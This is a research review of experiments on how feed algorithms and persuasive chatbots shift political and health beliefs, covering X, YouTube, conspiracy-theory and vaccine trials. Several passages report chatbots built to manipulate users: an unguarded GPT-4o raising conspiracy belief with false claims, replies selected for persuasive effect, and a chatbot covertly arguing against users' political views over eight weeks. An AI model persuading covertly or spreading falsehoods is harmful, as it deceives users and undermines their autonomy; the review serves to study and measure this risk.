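| Considers Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks of the algorithm, people who had started on the chronological feed gave answers much like those of people who had used the algorithm all along. People who turned the algorithm off also kept answering like its long-term users. Only the group that began and ended on the chronological feed answered differently. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm changes people within weeks and the change lasts. But the two left-hand columns contain different kinds of people from the two on the right, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

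### Why would switching off not undo switching on?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the algorithm shows people and how they respond. They paid some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20% more posts by conservatives and about 3% more by liberals. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Its posts were also more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed.

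Some people who saw the activists' posts began to follow the activists. Among participants who let the researchers collect data on which accounts they followed, switching the algorithm on increased the following of conservative activists by 0.18 SD but did not affect how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. Switching it off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

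These new follows also change a person's chronological feed. Suppose a man follows 40 accounts, none of them activists. The algorithm shows him posts by three activists, and he follows them. If he later returns to the chronological feed, it will still include their posts, which may be a large part of what he reads if they post often.

The researchers tested this by comparing participants' chronological feeds, including those of people assigned to the algorithm. Switching the algorithm on had raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points, an increase of 60%. The groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. This is good evidence that the algorithm's effects outlast its use.

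The evidence that the newly followed accounts explain the political effects is weaker. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off during the study, so Gauthier and colleagues infer what would happen to such a person from two separate groups. The posts the algorithm selected could also have persuaded people directly, and those people might have stayed persuaded even if they never saw another post from an activist. A trial could separate the two explanations by switching the algorithm on for several weeks, switching it off again, and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

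The asymmetry could instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older than people who started on the algorithmic feed, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to match the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also used the traits to predict which feed each person would start on. The effects differed significantly by actual starting feed, but not by predicted starting feed. Unmeasured traits could still explain the asymmetry, since neither check accounts for them.

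The two explanations imply different average effects across the platform. If switching the algorithm on has a lasting effect that is similar for everyone, X's algorithm may have moved users by about 0.12 SD on average, including the 76% who were already on it. If only the people who chose the chronological feed are sensitive to the algorithm, it would move 24% of participants by 0.12 SD and the rest by almost nothing, an average of about 0.03 SD. The experiment is consistent with both estimates because it could not randomize which feed people had originally chosen.

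Either way, researchers cannot assume that switching a system off restores the never-exposed baseline. If the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off, that would explain the null result in the Meta experiment as well as the one on X. It could also explain why leaving Facebook had some political effects in the deactivation trials when changing its algorithm did not. People who deactivate their accounts stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, including any the algorithm led them to, while people who only change feeds still see them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this cautiously, because Facebook and X differ and the deactivation results are uneven.

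The asymmetry could make Carroll and colleagues' penalty too small. If a developer estimated the baseline by switching off X's algorithm for seven weeks, the penalty for political change would be about zero. If the carry-over explanation is right, the correct figure is around 0.12 SD. The error would be largest for the most lasting changes, which are presumably the most important to penalize.

### Moving particular posts up or down

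Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, so we can't tell from either trial which kinds of post matter. A more selective experiment would keep the algorithm and change only the position of one kind of post in the feed. Until recently, researchers needed the platform's cooperation to do this. They rarely get it, as Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen point out in a commentary summarized in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

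Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) got around this obstacle in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a revised version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension intercepts a user's algorithmic feed on X before it appears on the screen. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, checks each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension can move any post that has at least four of them. This takes about three seconds when a user first opens the feed, and the control groups experienced the same delay.

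The researchers recruited US Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. It removed nothing, so participants could still reach those posts by scrolling (Stanford, 2025). In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

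The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison makes a shift of about two degrees sound dramatic, and it does not mean the effect would last three years.

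Each result alone is only moderately strong. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction in hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees for the increase, so either effect could be close to zero. Together they are more convincing because they point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts make people colder towards the other side. Short surveys within the feed also showed changes in the same directions. The results are unlikely to come from participants guessing the study's purpose, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

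The sizes of the effects are harder to explain. Participants initially saw about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the researchers' definition. Reducing exposure by 91% removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while increasing it by 23% added about 4. If each post had the same influence, the reduction should have had almost four times the effect of the increase, yet the two effects were about equal. The added posts may have been more noticeable, or the intervals may be wide enough to hide a large difference. It would be unwise to use these numbers to predict the effect of removing 50 posts.

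The effects on emotion faded quickly. In surveys shown within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. After the study, Piccardi and colleagues asked about emotions over the previous week and found no significant difference. They measured attitudes to the other party only until the day after the intervention, so the change in warmth may have faded soon afterwards too.

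Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization after seven weeks, but their results and these could easily both be correct, because the interventions were very different. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts they considered most likely to make people dislike the other party. Gauthier and colleagues changed the feed in many ways at once, including more entertainment, more activists and fewer news outlets, and some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. Participants in the 2024 study also had feeds full of posts about an election campaign.

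The re-ranking trial shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It does not measure how much X's own algorithm has changed those feelings, because everyone in the control groups kept using it. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that X already amplifies hostile posts, since political posts attracted more engagement than other posts in their data. However, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, so a system that maximizes engagement might favour politics in general without favouring hostility. Re-ranking also had no significant effect on how often people visited X or reshared posts. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to adopt such a ranking, though a larger study might find a small drop in either.

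### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Video platforms rely even more heavily on recommendations, and critics have long accused YouTube of using them to lead viewers towards extremism. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that resembled YouTube and used real political videos and recommendations collected from YouTube. Between 2021 and 2024, they ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

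In the first three experiments, each participant began with a "seed" video that argued for one side, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations, up to five in total. A balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not. People with strong views began with a video from their own side, and those in the middle got a side at random. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again right after.

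The slanted algorithm changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. It raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Only two of the comparisons on policy attitudes, both in the third experiment, showed a significant difference, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so larger effects are unlikely.

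Most people on the slanted algorithm watched nearly the same mix of videos as people on the balanced one. With four choices each, a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and half of one video per person. When Liu and colleagues varied the seed video, which changed at least one whole video, they did find some small effects on people with moderate views. These findings suggest that a modest change in recommendations changes viewing only modestly, too little to move opinions measurably in one sitting.

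The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment to test the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching. Participants watched an assigned sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference, though among moderates it still mattered whether the videos were liberal or conservative. The researchers also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme, and that the recommendations after extreme videos were slightly more moderate.

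An average session lasted 23 minutes, much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in a review of similar experiments in one journal. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of watching YouTube, and the recommendations did not adapt to anyone's viewing history. The real YouTube could also have influenced participants before the experiment. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

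Haroon and colleagues ran a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news led participants to watch more of it, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This makes it less likely that the artificial website fully explains the null results, although both experiments intervened after people had formed their viewing habits.

### Twitter's holdout

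Twitter (now X) came close to avoiding that problem. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a randomly chosen group of accounts on the chronological feed and maintained this holdout for years. Huszár and colleagues used the holdout in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) to study how much the algorithm amplified politicians' tweets.

Their outcome was amplification, meaning how much further a tweet reaches with the algorithm than without it. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses an equivalent formula based on what a reader sees. Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 1,000 tweets in a week and the algorithm shows her 200 of them, or 20%. If it treated all accounts alike, it would show her 20% of the tweets from any group of them. If the politicians she follows published 100 of the tweets and she saw 30 instead of the expected 20,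 their amplification is 30/20 − 1, or 50%. If she had seen only 10, it would be −50%.

Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured the political right. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* recounts that the algorithm amplified Republican members of the US Congress more than Democratic ones. This was years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his ownership cannot be the original cause of the tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023.

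Amplification measures what appears on people's screens, not what they come to believe. If the algorithm shows a woman 50% more tweets by Republicans, her amplification score is the same whether she comes to agree with them, becomes more hostile to them or scrolls past without reading.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports how readers said individual tweets made them feel. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that expressed more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD). Readers said the tweets it selected made them feel worse about that side (by 0.17 SD). But these are reactions to single tweets and may not accumulate. On the same platform in 2023, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on how people felt about the parties.

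A survey of Twitter's holdout could have shown whether such reactions build up over years. Users who had been in the holdout since 2016 had never had a ranked feed of their own. They still read posts by people who used the algorithm, but they were much closer to the never-exposed baseline than anyone who switches an algorithm off after years of use. Huszár and colleagues measured which politicians the algorithm amplified, but did not ask users in either group about their political views.

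## How far does one conversation with a persuasive chatbot move beliefs?

In trials of a single conversation, researchers can randomize people before the exposure begins, which avoids a weakness of the feed experiments. Participants may have used chatbots for years, but none has had this particular conversation, so the control group provides a baseline of people never exposed to it.

### The standard trial

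In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to do a control task or talk with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and they rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from what people thought beforehand.

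*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models, including several of the most advanced as of May 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1.

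The training developers add after a model's initial training seems to affect its persuasiveness more than the model's size does. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by only 8.6 points, though it was probably as large as the March 2025 version. By comparison, the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds about 1.6 points. They also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. Carroll and colleagues want to penalize this kind of incentive to choose replies for their effect on the user.

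Most of chatbots' persuasive effect seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to personal details added only about 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested opinions of candidates instead of policies, with experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, a brief chat moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence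 the direction of the vote* notes that these experiments and the British ones both found that the chatbots persuaded people more by accumulating factual claims than by psychological manipulation. Changes in candidate ratings do not measure how many votes would change, because a voter can warm to a candidate and still vote for the other one.

### Conspiracy theories, down and up

In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that personalized conversations with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even though many psychologists have assumed that evidence does little to change such beliefs. The reductions in their two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 SD, many times larger than any effect in the deactivation trials.

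Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why talking with a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model condensed this into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In one experiment, 903 believers either discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, read a single message it had written for them, or talked with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the conversation about the theory, but by only 1.4 points after the unrelated one. Adjusted for initial belief, the difference between these two groups was 13.1 points.

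The 13.1-point difference equals 0.88 SD, partly because the experiment admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, which kept the SD of the starting ratings to about 15 points. If that SD were 25, the same difference would be 0.52 SD. The effect is still large, but comparing it with the deactivation results in SDs exaggerates how much larger it is.

The single message achieved about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may account for anywhere from none of the effect to about two-fifths of it. In the other experiment, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. When they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the full version. Presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken the effect,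 though these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

If people change their minds because of claims that sound like evidence, false claims might work just as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had about the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation. After a second conversation corrected the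 false claims, it fell to 10%.

These experiments had no untreated arm. Random assignment in the first one supports the 25.7-point gap between the two groups, but splitting that gap into a rise and a fall assumes that nobody's belief would have changed without the conversation. This assumption is reasonable, since people in similar trials who talked about unrelated subjects hardly changed their beliefs.

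The researchers could control the direction of the effect more easily than its size. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points while the fall remained at 11.0. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, corrections left people who had heard the case for a theory 5.8 points less convinced of it than they had been at the start.

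A conspiracy theory that is only days old may be harder for a chatbot to counter, because few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations about the theories lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points, respectively, compared with an unrelated chat. In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

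### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Comparing chatbots with human persuaders helps show whether 10 or 13 points is a lot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had chatbots and people argue for the same ten UK policies by text. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

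| Persuader | Change in opinion relative to control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (several leading models) | About 13 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results could be due to chance.

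The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. Normally it sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

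This explanation suggests that the advantage depends on the medium. A reader can skim 300 words in the time a debater needs to type a sentence, but a listener could not take in speech at that rate. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a canvasser at someone's door, or with a friend whose judgment the person already trusts.

### Signing petitions and giving money

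People can change their answer on a survey slider without acting differently afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. In the first of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the second, which used new strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

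The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Among eight strategies in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue had one of the largest effects on support for a petition but the smallest effect on signing it (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points). Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. With so few conditions, that result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, which rules out a close relationship but not a moderate one.

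The mismatch may arise partly because opinions and actions change in different people. The chatbot affected support mainly among participants who did not already back the petition, and signing mainly among those who did. A woman who has favoured nuclear disarmament for years may sign because a chatbot asks her to, without changing her mind. If a developer's baseline covered only her opinions, it would miss that influence.

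The trial against human persuaders included a similar test with money. After talking with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to a neutral chat, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is a fairly easy decision, so these figures may not apply to larger gifts.

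A vaccine chatbot tested in China changed parents' actions without clearly changing their stated willingness to vaccinate. Parents of middle-school girls had two weeks' access to the chatbot, which covered vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports that 7.1% of them scheduled or obtained the vaccine, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. The share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. More than 70% of parents were already willing at the start, so the chatbot may have helped them act on an existing intention.

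### What did the control group read?

The clearest demonstration that the choice of control can decide a trial's conclusion also comes from a study of HPV vaccination. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) randomized 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine. Some parents received no message. Others spent at least three minutes reading official public health material or chatting with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version wrote in its usual style and the other gave short, conversational replies.

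Compared with no message, the chatbot's usual style raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.48 SD, its conversational style by 0.33 SD, and the official text by 0.53 SD. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results in points for the 930 parents in its main analysis. Intention was 10.3 points higher with the usual style and 7.1 points higher with the conversational style than with no message. The usual style did not differ detectably from the official text, but intention was 5.2 points lower with the conversational style than with the official text. No group became more likely to report having vaccinated their child.

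Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* quotes the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." That is true for a health agency that already has good leaflets. But comparing the chatbot to nothing may be right for a parent who would never have opened a leaflet. For a parent who would otherwise have spent the evening reading anti-vaccine posts, the chatbot's effect might be larger than either comparison suggests.

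Several of the other trials also included written material, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of control. The figures below are effects in the intended direction on scales of 0 to 100.

| Subject of the conversation | Effect compared with no persuasion | Effect compared with written material | Written material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK policies, GPT-4o | About 10 | 2.9 | 200-word message by GPT-4o |
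| A conspiracy theory the person believes | 13.1 | 2.8 (could be chance) | One message tailored to the person |
| Trump assassination attempt | 7.0 | 5.6 | List of known facts |
| Kirk assassination | 7.5 | 6.5 | List of known facts |
| HPV vaccination, usual style | 10.3 | No detectable difference | Official health material |

The conversation's advantage was smallest where the written material was strong. The official HPV text was about 600 words long, roughly as much as the chatbots wrote in an average conversation. Tailored messages about a conspiracy theory addressed the reader's own reasons for believing it, while the lists of facts about the assassinations did not and moved belief by only about a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages about controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive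 than a generic one. The evidence suggests that much of a chatbot's effect comes from delivering relevant information, which a good page of text can also do if it exists and the person reads it.

Differences in time can also distort the comparison. Sehgal and colleagues describe a trial by Xu and others in which a chatbot beat a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control by about 4 points. Participants had to spend only one minute with the brochure, but they talked with the chatbot for twelve minutes on average. The result therefore combines the effects of conversation and of extra time spent thinking about the vaccine.

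### Could the procedure produce the effect?

A participant who has just spent ten minutes hearing why she is wrong may lower her rating out of politeness, or because she has guessed what the researchers hope to find. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as cats, feels no such pressure, so comparing the two groups can't rule out these explanations.

Participants who guess a study's purpose may report the change they think the researchers want, and the evidence only partly rules this out. In one version of the conspiracy trial, Costello and colleagues told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, not detectably different from the 10.9 in the usual version. The effect evidently does not require secrecy, but people who know the purpose could still be going along with it. The same doubt applies to the election experiments, where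 participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the HPV trial, Sehgal and colleagues collected the first rating at least a week before the conversation, so that parents would find it harder to remember their answer and adjust it to please anyone. The chatbots still had more effect than no message, which suggests that politeness is not the whole explanation. The petition results also suggest this, because people are unlikely to hand over an email address just to be polite.

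Dropout could also bias the comparison. In the conspiracy experiment with the single message, 5.1% of people assigned to the full conversation left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% in the message group and 2.4% in the control group. If the chatbot drove away the people it failed to persuade, it would look more effective than it was. When Costello and colleagues included the people who left and assumed their beliefs had not changed, the effect fell only slightly, to 12.5 points. Even if all 18 people who left the full conversation had become completely certain of the theory, the average fall in belief in that group would have been about 12.9 points instead of 14.6.

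The participants' attention is the hardest thing to reproduce outside a trial. Everyone in the large 2025 study had signed up for a paid survey, though they stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have stopped after two without losing their fee. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their petition trials also benefited from this "captive attention". If one in twenty people accepted a campaign's offer of a conversation, and those who accepted moved by 10 points, the average effect across everyone contacted would be half a point. The people who accept may also be easier or harder to persuade than trial participants.

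### What remains after weeks or months

The immediate effects fade considerably. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversation. In the HPV trial, the chatbots' effect was no longer detectable after 15 days, but the official text still raised parents' intention by 7.1 points then and by 7.4 points after 45 days. If the trial had ended on the first day, the text and the usual-style chatbot would have seemed about equally useful.

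In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the contest with human persuaders again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, and the AI's small advantage remained after reweighting for dropout. The AI's effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

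Together, the two sets of trials suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer. If the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and issues, and the later estimate is very uncertain. Politeness could explain some of the 11 points that disappeared, but it cannot easily explain the part that lasted.

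Because the effect fades, any penalty on a chatbot for changing its user would depend on when the change is measured. A penalty based on ratings taken right after the conversation would be nearly seven times as large as one based on ratings taken months later. Neither is simply wrong, since even a week-long change could affect a vote if the conversation takes place just before an election.

There is weaker evidence that conversations affect beliefs they didn't cover. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about the later incident would be hidden from most people. But assignment to the chatbot made no detectable difference when they repeated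 the test after the Kirk experiment, measuring conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. It did lower general belief in conspiracies by 3.3 points, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

A small study of moral judgments appears to contradict the general pattern of fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7.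 Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation. The design could also make chance changes look like persuasion. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Some very high or very low ratings are partly accidental and tend to be less extreme the next time, even if nobody argues with the person. The neutral cases averaged about 5.4, so they had less room to drift this way. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would be a simpler safeguard. They also infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found both chatbots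 equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them.

None of these trials shows how the effects of many conversations combine. Suppose one conversation moves a person by 10 points, 40% of the effect remains a month later, and she has another like it every month. If the effects add up, she will be 14 points from her baseline after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and will level off just below 17. But she might tire of the same arguments, or start to rely on the chatbot and move further each time. Only longer trials, such as a recent eight-week field experiment, can distinguish these possibilities.

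## Do the effects appear in everyday chatbot use?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment that tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views during ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

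Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as far. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The measured effect of 0.034 SD is small enough that the true effect could be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. If people's initial attitudes explain half of the variation in their final ones, adjusting for them reduces the margin to about 0.06 SD. With either margin, the true effect is very unlikely to be near 0.36 SD.

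All three groups had a chatbot, so the trial measures what covert persuasion adds to chatbot use, not the effect of chatbot use itself.

### Did people resist the argument or seldom meet it?

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never mention the policy in eight weeks. The estimate of 0.034 SD averages over everyone assigned to that chatbot, including any such people. It equals the share of participants who encountered the argument multiplied by the average effect on them, so a small effect on many people or a larger effect on a few could produce the same estimate.

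| Share who met the covert argument | Average effect on those who met it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 25% | 0.136 SD |
| 9.4% | 0.36 SD, the same as the overt conversation |

Covert persuasion barely works if everyone encountered the argument. But if only one person in eleven did, because people rarely talked about the policy, it may work as well as an overt conversation. In that case, a chatbot that covertly argued about something its users discuss every week could have ten times the effect.

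Transcripts could help settle this if researchers compare people who raised the policy with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. If the two chatbots behave identically until the subject first comes up, chance alone decides which chatbot those people were using. Comparing people who bring up economic policy to people who never do would reintroduce self-selection, because the two groups differ.

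Fading might explain part of the gap between the covert and overt results. A covert argument in the second week would have had six weeks to wear off, whereas the overt conversation came at the end. In the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss in an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people, described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot initially moved attitudes by 0.363 points on the rating scale, and 0.206 points of that shift (57%) remained five weeks later. At those rates, the effect of Kalla's overt conversation would still have been between 0.14 and 0.21 SD after about a month, at least four times the covert result.

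Secrecy is an unlikely explanation. In one of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the version told to persuade. A trial reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) even suggests that secrecy helps a persuader. In the trial, 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Telling them that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, while telling them only that it was an AI made no meaningful difference. Costello and colleagues detected no reduction from a similar warning, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a reduction of up to about six points, so the two results are compatible.

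A covert chatbot probably has less room to argue. In the usual version of the conspiracy experiment, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, presumably almost all about the theory. A point about trade policy inside an answer about laptop prices has to be much shorter, or the user will wonder why it is there. Halving the length of the replies in the conspiracy experiment made no detectable difference, but the shorter replies still came to 588 words per conversation, far more than a passing remark.

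### Who already has people's attention?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Political campaigns have had difficulty getting voters into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 voters targeted. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average effect across all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points.

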